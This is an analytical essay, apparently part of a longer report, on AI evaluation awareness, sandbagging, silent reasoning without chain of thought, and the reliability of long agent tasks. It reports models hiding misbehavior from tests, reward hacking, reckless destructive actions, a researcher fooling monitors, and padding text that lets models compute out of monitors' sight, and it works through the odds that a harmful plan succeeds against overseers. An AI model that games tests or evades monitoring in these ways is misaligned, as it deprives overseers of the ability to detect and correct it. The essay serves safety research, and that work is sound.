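Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. It belongs mostly to the third part of situational awareness, since the model must infer something about its present circumstances, but it also relies on knowing what tests look like.

The most direct way to measure whether a model can recognize tests is to show it transcripts and ask which ones are tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly identified alignment tests from their transcripts and often understood exactly what they were for. Recognizing a test when asked is easier than thinking of the possibility in the middle of a task, so researchers also count how often models mention unprompted, in their answers or chains of thought, that they might be in a test. This is called verbalized evaluation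 awareness. Researchers also look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity.

The last two methods can give very different results. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared them on six open models. They wrote a probe, a simple formula that scores how closely a model's internal activity on a new prompt resembles its activity during a test. To build it, they took 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in internal activity between them. They then tried the probe on 100 real user conversations and 100 prompts from a test of honesty.

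In every model, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Picking the best of many layers inflates the score, and some layers did worse than chance. Test prompts also tend to differ from ordinary conversations in style, which could account for part of the separation. Still, random probes did not separate the prompts this way, so the models seem to represent something about whether a prompt is a test.

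The models' responses almost never mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, grade 3,000 responses from each model to the honesty test, from 0 for no sign of evaluation awareness to 3 for adapting strategically to the test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses got a 0, and nearly all the rest got a 1, for weak or ambiguous signs. The probe's scores were also poor predictors of these grades, with a correlation of at most 0.19. But when the researchers pushed a model's internal activity toward the test-like side, its responses mentioned tests more. The internal signal can therefore influence what a model writes, but a developer who reads only the model's output will miss most of it.

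Training can increase evaluation awareness even when nobody intends it. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of verbalized evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Heidari and colleagues found a smaller rise in Olmo3-32B, an open model whose developers released versions from successive training stages. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in under 1% of responses from the version without further training and about 6% from the version trained to reason. The two studies used different tests, so their percentages can't be combined into one trend. A higher rate could also mean that a model writes down more of what it already recognized.

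Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models show the same difficulty. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model did better than its predecessor on the measure of verbalized evaluation awareness, but could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being tested about 30% more than Opus 4.6 did. It says Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and their wording than to any large change in the model's reasoning. Anthropic later found significantly more verbalized evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading "significant, and not always verbalized".

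The rates at which models say they are being tested have therefore risen and fallen from model to model for reasons that may have little to do with how well the models recognize tests. They are best read as a minimum for how often models recognize tests, and only if the models mean what they write.

How well a model can recognize tests also depends on the tests. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish training from testing if the two are identical. The same should hold for testing and deployment, so a developer could lower evaluation awareness by making tests more realistic, without changing the model.

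### How recognition distorts other measurements

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the tasks it thinks are real and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. It recognizes 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. It will therefore misbehave in 0.1% of tests and 0.9% of real tasks, a rate nine times higher than in tests. A developer who runs 1,000 tests still has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one case. If the model recognizes 99.9% of tests, that chance drops to about 1%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how tests can remain useful when a model recognizes most of them and become nearly useless when it recognizes almost all of them.

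Heidari and colleagues cite a case, which Anthropic disclosed in 2026, where an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes tests in which Gemini reasoned explicitly that its environment was contrived and then took the undesired action, sometimes more often than it otherwise would have. It typically treated the environment as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. In such cases a test overstates how often the model would misbehave in real use, so developers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that the true rate is always higher than the measured one.

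Poor evaluation awareness can also be dangerous, because a model that mistakes real use for a test can do real damage. In the cybersecurity incident mentioned earlier, the model kept describing a real setting as a simulation. A model that could reliably recognize real use might be safer in this respect, provided it had no goal to hide.

Evaluation awareness can also distort tests of capability, because a model that recognizes a test may sandbag. Balesni and colleagues cite 2024 research in which AI agents strategically pretended to be less capable than they were. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 System Cards*, a newsletter summary, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex occasionally did something similar, though a secondhand summary is weak evidence of intent. Sandbagging would make a model's success rate at a harmful plan look lower than it is, and hiding bad behavior would make its attempt rate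 look lower than it is. The expected harm from deliberate misbehavior depends on both rates.

Balesni and colleagues suggest three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging. A developer could show that the model can't sandbag, monitor its reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or take steps to prevent it. The main proposed way to prevent it is to train the model on examples of excellent performance on tasks just like those in the test. A model that does well on the examples should find it hard to feign inability on the test. This works best for single questions. In a long agent task, each step builds on the model's own earlier steps, so the model soon ends up in situations unlike the examples and might notice the difference. The examples also have to come from a source that isn't itself sandbagging.

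They also propose testing models at regular intervals of general capability and investigating any sudden drop or plateau. Gemini 3 Pro's results warrant investigation by that standard, because it scored much lower than the Gemini 2.5 models on one of the stealth tasks. The drop is only weak evidence of sandbagging, since new models often get worse at particular tasks for ordinary reasons. Google DeepMind also judged 99.98% of the model's chains of thought comprehensible, which should make openly planned sandbagging easier to find. But the external reviewers later objected that Google DeepMind had not proved that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't sandbagging in its original tests.

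Situational awareness is especially hard to test because it is one of the abilities a model needs to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Balesni and colleagues note that a developer therefore can't defend a test of these abilities by arguing that the model is unable to sandbag. A model could score low because it lacks situational awareness or because it has enough to hide it. A high score is much harder to fake, so errors caused by sandbagging will make the ability appear to arrive later than it does.

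### Shortcuts without a model of the overseers

The agent that wrote the expected answers into its invoice program shows how little situational awareness some deliberate misbehavior needs. It had to know that tests would score the program and that the instructions called for a general solution. It could have found all the information it used in the task's files and instructions, without knowing that it was a language model, who had deployed it, or whether anyone would read its code.

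Whether this agent had situational awareness depends on the definition. Google DeepMind's 2026 definition is "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting", and a scoring test is arguably such a detail. By this definition the agent had a little situational awareness, but so does almost any agent that can use a computer. Berglund and colleagues' much stricter definition requires a model to understand how developers build and test models like it about as well as a human engineer does, to recognize which stage of that process it is in, and to know that all this applies to itself. The agent met none of these conditions and still cheated. So the claim that deliberate misbehavior requires situational awareness is false under the strict definition. It is true under the loose one, but almost every current agent meets that requirement.

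Recent models also seem to have the information needed to make such acts deliberate. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal activity indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Such awareness requires some grasp of what people would object to, but not of how they might find out.

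Situational awareness matters more for whether misbehavior survives testing. An agent with no model of its overseers has no reason to take fewer shortcuts in a test than in real use, so a developer who tests it thoroughly should see the shortcuts and can try to train them away. An agent that recognizes tests could behave well until deployment. Berglund and colleagues call this a silent failure of safety tests, and add that the most dangerous cases also involve misaligned goals and an ability to form long-term plans. Harm from simple shortcuts could therefore begin early but remain limited if developers keep finding and fixing them. Developers are less likely to catch misbehavior before release if the agent can tell when to hide it.

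### Whether the ability has already arrived

Berglund and colleagues hoped to forecast when situational awareness would arrive by measuring how its building blocks improved with model size. In 2023 they thought that base models at the level of GPT-3, which are trained only to predict text, had weak situational awareness at best and did not know that they were language models. No series of comparable measurements connects those models to the models of 2026, because the early datasets consist largely of questions, Google DeepMind's tasks require an agent to act, and the rate at which models verbalize situational awareness changes with their style.

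Models nonetheless have the components of situational awareness to different degrees. Knowledge about language models is probably no longer a constraint, because models train on the papers and code that describe how developers build and test them, and each published test adds to this material. Many recent models can recognize tests, though unreliably. Heidari and colleagues think this ability is unlikely to decline, since earlier research found that it increases with model size. The evidence is most mixed on whether models can actively seek information about their deployment. Gemini 3 Pro failed eight of Google DeepMind's eleven tasks in late 2025, but the field moves fast and that result is now old. The RobotCorp safety case says that OpenAI's agents showed situational awareness in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

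Agents probably already have enough situational awareness for shortcuts and small acts of sabotage, so it no longer limits when these could happen. A self-sustaining operation would require an agent to keep track of what people know and how they are responding for weeks or months, while those people try to mislead it. Changing a setting that blocks a task and recognizing a contrived test are both poor evidence of that ability.

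In the invented table, if situational awareness arrived earlier, only the route that combines weak oversight with many copies would open sooner. One of the other two would still open in year 2, when agents acquire enough planning ability, and the other in year 5, when they acquire enough stealth.

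## Long-range planning and strategic judgment

"Long-horizon" ability covers at least four things: carrying out a long task someone else has specified, choosing intermediate goals, anticipating opponents, and holding one aim across sessions. An agent can be very good at one of these and bad at another, and different harmful plans require different ones. The invented dates include only one for planning, year 2, as though it were a single ability.

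### Buying forty plots of land

Suppose a company wants to build a warehouse on land that belongs to 40 owners. It gives an agent just enough money to buy all 40 plots at a fair price. Over three weeks, the agent traces the owners, values the land, drafts contracts and files the paperwork, all without an error. It buys the plots one at a time, in the company's name. After the sixth sale, the remaining owners realize that the company needs every plot, and they triple their prices. The agent can afford only 11 more, so the company ends up with 17 plots and can't build the warehouse.

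This agent is excellent at carrying out a long task, but it failed because it never considered what the owners would conclude from its purchases. Being able to work for three months instead of three weeks would not have helped.

Even with no one opposing it, the agent could have ruined the project by choosing poor intermediate goals. The instructions didn't mention checking whether the ground could support a warehouse, but an agent with good judgment would check before it bought anything. The agent could also have lost track of its goal. If it starts each day with only its own notes, and the notes gradually change from "buy these 40 plots" to "buy cheap land in this area", it may do each day's work well and still buy land the company can't use.

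An agent carrying out a harmful plan has to anticipate how its overseers will react. They see some of what it does, draw conclusions and change the rules, so they may well stop it even if it carries out its original plan perfectly. The agent has less to anticipate when its overseers pay less attention.

### Evidence that the abilities come apart

In early 2026, METR studied the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. These projects included rewriting existing programs, finding security flaws and making code run faster. The agents were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or the ability to model adversaries.

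One of the tests was MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents can do this for programs that would take a person weeks. The work is long, but the agent doesn't have to decide what the program should do, it can check its progress by comparing its program's behavior with the original's, and nobody is trying to stop it.

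The weaknesses are harder to quantify. METR drew on six benchmarks, information from the companies, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. "Significantly weaker" is therefore an overall judgment, not a score that can be plotted over time. It also describes models from early 2026, and the July attack on Hugging Face suggests that agents' stealth may have improved within months.

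METR's better-known tests of task length could not have revealed a weakness at anticipating opponents, because none of the original tasks involved coordinating or competing with other agents. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes this from METR's own list of differences between those tasks and real ones. All the tasks also allowed automatic scoring, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgments. The ability to carry out long tasks is useful both for transforming the economy and for endangering people, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will do either. But an agent could do very well on those tasks and still fail to buy the 40 plots.

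The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model as fast as possible, gives some evidence about choosing intermediate goals. Volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six AI models try to improve an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and other operating costs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 of labor on each 1%, though it stressed that the figure is very uncertain. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would produce a speedup of about 4%.

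People spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so much of the work lies in deciding what to try. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many weren't very original. The agents fell short here even though training time is easy to measure, so having an easy measure evidently doesn't guarantee good ideas about what to test. However, gains as small as 1% are also hard to tell from random noise.

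OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run its models. Writing this code sounds more like execution than strategy, yet it has the lowest success rate of the three. Some of the differences between these rates must therefore come from things other than judgment, such as unfamiliar code or the length of the tasks.

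Researchers have the least evidence on whether agents can hold one aim across sessions. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. It knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. These findings are mostly evidence about what agents are inclined to do, but the lack of known cases also means that researchers have had few chances to see whether an agent with an unwanted goal would still pursue it weeks later.

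### METR's judgment tasks

METR has since tried to test judgment more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

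According to the press account, METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, but both can be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to want to use. In that case, the models have improved noticeably but still don't produce work that a specialist would adopt.

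Designing an evaluation is a fairly good test of choosing intermediate goals, because the designer has to pick a question worth asking and foresee how the answer could be misleading. It is a weaker test of anticipating opponents, since a good designer considers how a model might cheat, but no model responds to the design while the designer is working on it. Scoring philosophical arguments tests whether a model can recognize quality without an answer key. An agent needs a similar ability to choose between plans, although bad plans eventually fail, unlike bad philosophical arguments, which may never be decisively tested.

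Both tasks also depend on human judges. If two careful people would score an argument differently, even a model with excellent judgment will disagree with at least one of them, which limits how precisely such tasks can measure progress. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Why it matters whether a plan must be written out

An agent that can plan may still be unable to hide its planning. Today's leading models do a limited number of sequential computations for each word or word fragment they produce. To reason through more steps, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. METR concluded from information about the models' architecture that the most capable model at each of the four companies could not do long serial reasoning without its chain of thought. A harmful plan that requires such reasoning will therefore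 leave a written trace.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thought that getting past monitors would be very hard for current models, which have to brainstorm in text that monitors can read.

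The reasoning also has to reflect the model's actual plans. A model trained to write reassuring reasoning might do so regardless of its plans. The companies told METR that they did not intentionally train their models' reasoning to look legible.

In a podcast interview, *The most important graph in AI right now*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, warned that people had started to take for granted that models reason poorly unless they do it "out loud in English". She thought this might stop being true.

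### The silent-reasoning horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Its silent-reasoning horizon is its time horizon when it isn't allowed to write out its reasoning.

To estimate it, researchers collect problems and estimate how long each takes a person. They then make the model answer immediately, often with a single word or number. Success becomes less likely as problems get longer, and the researchers fit a curve to the results:

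*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (problem length / horizon)^k)*

When the problem length equals the horizon, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. The exponent k describes how quickly success falls as problems get longer. If k is small, the curve is nearly flat, so small changes in the data can move the estimated horizon a long way.

By this method, GPT-5.5 had a silent-reasoning horizon of about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from under a minute to about an hour. In September 2026, researchers ran OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on 37 benchmarks of the same kind, 31 of which require a very short answer. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the method began to fail. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the slope k was only about 0.28, so the fitted chance of success fell from 80% on problems that take a person one minute to 50% on problems that take 2.5 hours.

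The researchers did not believe the figure of 2.5 hours, because their collection contained too few long problems to show where Astra starts to fail. They therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would get every problem wrong. This reduced the best-fitting horizon to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered gave about 9 minutes instead, which is probably too low because it discards the model's best results. They concluded that Astra's horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

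The estimate depends heavily on the number of imaginary benchmarks added. The table gives results for different numbers of them. The imaginary benchmark with the shortest problems contains two-hour problems.

| Imaginary benchmarks added | Median estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
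| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

The lower limit hardly moves, so the data support a horizon of at least several minutes. The upper limit comes almost entirely from the assumption that Astra would fail every long problem. Critics pointed out that nobody knows whether it would, and that it might well solve some problems that take people two to four hours. The researchers called their analysis rough and said reliable measurements would need new, longer tasks.

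The UK AI Security Institute puts the silent-reasoning horizon for mathematics at about 30 minutes. The other researchers' result for Astra on competition mathematics, roughly 17 to 41 minutes, is consistent with this. An earlier median forecast had the horizon possibly exceeding 7 minutes by 2028. If the September estimate is roughly right, Astra passed 7 minutes more than a year early.

### How much planning fits into a silent half hour

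These numbers vary enormously between benchmarks, so they don't measure the length of plan that Astra can make in its head. Its horizon was between 1.7 and 4.8 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions, but about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle in which each choice constrains the others, and about 17 seconds for the Tower of London, a puzzle that psychologists use to test planning. The Tower of London is the most direct test of planning in the collection, and the result suggests that Astra's silent planning is much weaker than its silent pattern recognition. But Astra solved 70% of the Tower of London puzzles, against 37% for GPT-5.5, so planning is improving too.

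Astra also scored 85% on a set of open-ended problems about strategic scheming, where GPT-5.5 had scored 36%. A model can therefore answer some strategic questions well without writing any reasoning. Perhaps it recognizes a familiar kind of situation, as an experienced chess player sees a good move at once. A plan that has to work against alert overseers would probably take more than recognition, because the agent must work out how they would respond and what it would do next.

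At 80% reliability rather than 50%, Astra's silent-reasoning horizon is only 1 to 1.5 minutes, and this figure barely depends on the imaginary benchmarks. If a plan needs ten separate silent judgments and any mistake ruins it, the plan has about an 11% chance of succeeding when each judgment has an 80% chance of being right, and about a 0.1% chance when each has a 50% chance.

However, an agent on a long task can reason silently at every step. If it could combine these short bursts of reasoning, it could plan further ahead than its horizon for a single answer suggests. Later steps in a session can draw on some of the model's earlier internal activity, but longer chains of reasoning still have to pass through text. Usually only saved text carries over between sessions, so an agent with a complicated plan would have to write some of it down, where overseers could find it. It wouldn't need to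 write down an aim that came from training, because the model starts every session with that aim.

A model can do silent computation while processing irrelevant text. When the researchers padded competition mathematics questions with 500 counting numbers, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points from a baseline of 77%. The numbers carried no information about the problem, so they seem to have helped by giving the model more room to compute. On one of the scheming benchmarks, however, shorter padding made Astra's results worse. A monitor that looks for suspicious sentences would find nothing in this padding, whether or not the model was using it to compute.

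### Is judgment the last missing ability?

One view of these results is that agents can already do most of what a dangerous plan requires and lack only judgment. Judgment might lag because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed, and it is harder to tell when judgment has succeeded. A computer can run code or check a proof thousands of times a day, but it may take a year to find out whether a model's proposed research direction was good, and people may still disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* makes the related point that tasks with checkable answers are natural targets for reinforcement learning, so progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much.

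Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring biases benchmarks toward clearly defined tasks and hides how messy real work is. He thinks the gap between benchmark forecasts and real performance is growing. If so, rapid progress on benchmarks could continue for some time without agents becoming good strategists.

The opposing view is that training will soon give agents judgment, as it gave them coding skill. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on real research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. These tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. However, OpenAI also reports that people remain central to its research. The change in METR's grades for evaluation design also supports this view. If Opus 5.5 went from clearly failing to barely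 passing in a year, another year might bring designs that METR would use.

AI may also speed up the training itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an investigation with unusual access to company data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the following 12 months, but said it was not confident about this. METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to verify, so its estimate can't show that judgment improved at the same rate. Outsiders also can't do much to check the conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR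 found most informative.

METR found agents weak at stealth and at modeling adversaries, as well as at judgment. These abilities may improve at different speeds with training. Choosing research directions gives slow and ambiguous feedback, while a negotiation or a simulated contest between attackers and defenders also requires strategy but gives a clear training signal within hours. So agents might learn to anticipate opponents before they learn to choose good research projects. However, skill in simulated contests might not carry over to real overseers, who can change the rules or switch the agent off.

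The case for steady improvement seems stronger than the case for a lasting barrier, but we can't derive a date from it. "Clearly below the bar" and "borderline above the bar" are two verbal grades on one kind of task, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

Poor judgment about opponents wouldn't delay the harm much under weak oversight, because an agent could cause it with competent execution and passable intermediate goals. Under strong oversight, the agent has to predict what its overseers will notice and how they will react. In the invented timeline, if it learned to do this only in year 7, harm by this route would become possible in year 7 instead of year 5, even if every other ability arrived on time.

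## Reliable execution, and how errors both cause accidents and spoil plans

An agent with excellent strategic judgment can still fail because it mistypes a file name halfway through a task. Better reliability therefore prevents accidents and also helps harmful plans succeed. The two effects can differ greatly in size, depending on how long the task is and whether the agent can undo its mistakes.

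### A hundred steps at 99%

Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the task. If errors at different steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a task of 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

These figures assume that the agent never repairs anything. If it makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a fraction r of its errors, then

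*P(success over n steps) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n*

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors succeeds about 90% of the time over 100 steps and 37% of the time over 1,000. The repairs have the same effect as making a tenth as many errors, so the agent can take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Some errors can't be repaired. An agent can't take back an email it sent to the wrong customer, or an alarm that alerted its overseers during a harmful plan. If one error in five immediately alerts someone and the agent repairs nine in ten of the rest, its chance of getting through 100 steps falls from 90% to 76%.

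The assumption that errors are independent matters as much as the 99%. An agent could misunderstand its task in one run out of 100, get every step of that run wrong, and make no mistakes in the other 99. It would also get 99% of its steps right on average, but it would complete 99% of its tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, similarly warns against multiplying the reliabilities of the parts of a multi-agent system without evidence that they fail independently. The errors of real agents probably cluster to some extent, which would make 37% too low.

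By the same arithmetic, better reliability makes accidents less likely but harmful plans more likely to succeed, especially long ones. If errors fall from 1% of steps to 0.1%, an agent makes a tenth as many errors that could cause an accident. A harmful plan of 100 steps becomes about two and a half times as likely to succeed, while one of 1,000 steps becomes about 8,500 times as likely, going from hopeless to plausible. Short acts of sabotage gain little, because agents can mostly carry them out already.

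### Ord's half-life

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so researchers usually measure their length by the time a skilled person needs. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model of how success declines with length. If an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of human work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

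*P(success) = 2^(−t/h)*

where h is its 50% time horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any other level of reliability. The 80% horizon is 0.32h and the 99% horizon is 0.0145h, about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. The horizon would therefore have to double about six times before agents could complete with 99% reliability the tasks they now complete half the time. Ord estimated that this would take about four years at the seven-month doubling time METR had measured when he wrote.

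Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to be better at recovering. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% success on tasks of 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord noted that this difference could also result from averaging people of different abilities.

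GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits the constant-failure-rate model less well. METR measured its 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, so Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, but the measured value was about 30. This gap alone is weak evidence, since the 95% interval for the 80% horizon ran from 9 to 80 minutes. However, GPT-5 had a similar gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, also found that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

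So success falls more gradually with task length than Ord's model predicts from the 50% horizon, with agents doing worse on short tasks and better on very long ones. METR's standard curve and the Weibull curve, 2^(−(t/h)^k), can each pass through both of METR's measurements for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the Weibull curve, k below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and here k is about 0.67.

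| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a task of 10.8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 52 minutes | 2 minutes 21 seconds | 6% |
| METR's standard curve | 30 minutes (fitted) | 36 seconds | 24% |
| Weibull | 30 minutes (fitted) | 18 seconds | 17% |

The last two curves agree exactly at 50% and 80% but differ by a factor of two at 99%. Ord found in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this gap is about twentyfold when both curves are fitted to METR's full data, and he concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". This uncertainty makes it harder to forecast when AI agents could carry out plans that allow almost no mistakes.

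Flawed tests can also shorten time horizons at high reliability. If one task in ten is impossible because its instructions are ambiguous, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%. METR found seven problematic tasks when it reviewed failed runs, and leaving them out raised the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 3 hours 28 minutes. Some recorded failures were cases of cheating. If METR had counted reward hacks as successes, the horizon would have been 3 hours 50 minutes, so part of what looks like unreliability is deliberate misbehavior.

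### Does failure become less likely as a task goes on?

In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had found k below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. He took this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. If he is right, a harmful plan that has run for a few hours without failing is more likely to succeed than it was at the start.

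But the same curve can arise when an agent's failure rate on each task stays constant. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of nine hours. The agent then has a 50% horizon of about 2.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about 38 minutes, whereas a single constant rate would predict an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. The hourly failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer only because most of the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

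*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, METR's standard curve could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. If the ratio is strictly less than a quarter, as it was for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the curve could equally come from tasks on which the failure rate rises or falls. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these possibilities.

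Running the same task several times can help test whether an agent's failure rate is constant during a task. If it is, succeeding in two separate runs is as likely as succeeding once on a task twice as long. This also holds for averages over many tasks, provided that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty. The horizon for succeeding four times in a row should therefore be a quarter of the horizon for succeeding once. An analysis that Zhao cites found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Successes were more repeatable than they would be with a constant failure rate, which suggests that the failure rate rises during the task.

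Zhao's own estimates support the same conclusion, with large reservations. No model's failure rate clearly fell during a task, and the rates of the five strongest models in METR's older data appeared to rise. In the newer data, three of the five strong models that could be tested this way also showed a rise when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. The effect disappeared for all ten strong models when Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had timed with real people. Human time may also be a loose measure of difficulty for an AI, in which case the failure rate could appear to rise without anything changing during the task. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, though Zhao reports having checked the proofs. It undermines the claim that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but doesn't establish the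 opposite. To decide between the two, researchers would have to run agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

### Trying again

The earlier calculation about repeated attempts works for any chance of success and any level of oversight. Let q be an agent's chance of success on one attempt and d the chance that overseers catch a failure and end the series. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, ends the series with probability (1 − q)d, and otherwise leaves the agent where it started. With no limit on the number of attempts,

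*P(eventual success) = q / (q + (1 − q)d)*

If an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts and overseers catch half its failures, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If they catch only one failure in a hundred, that chance rises to 84%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1% of failures caught | 10% caught | 50% caught | All caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
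| 20% | 96% | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| 80% | Nearly 100% | 98% | 89% | 80% |

Under the weakest oversight in the table, raising the agent's success rate from 5% to 80% hardly changes its chance of eventual success, because at 5% it can already succeed by trying repeatedly. When overseers catch every failure, the same improvement makes eventual success 16 times as likely. Reliability therefore matters most where oversight is good. When a company monitors its agents closely, their errors give it a lot of protection, which it loses as they become more reliable.

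An agent's chance of success could rise quickly as its horizon grows. By Ord's formula, doubling the horizon raises a 5% chance of success on a given task to the square root of 5%, or about 22%. If half of all failures are caught and the agent tries again after the rest, its chance of eventual success rises from 10% to 37%. A second doubling raises it to 64%.

The retry formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But an agent may fail because a particular plan is beyond it, and then trying again won't help. In the extreme case, an agent with a 5% average success rate could always carry out one plan in 20 and never the other 19, so repeating a plan would gain it nothing. According to research that Zhao cites, when agents in METR's data ran the same task several times, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases. About 60% would be expected if the runs were independent.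 The formula therefore probably overstates what blind repetition can achieve, though it may understate what an agent could do if it learned from each failure.

### Two deleted databases

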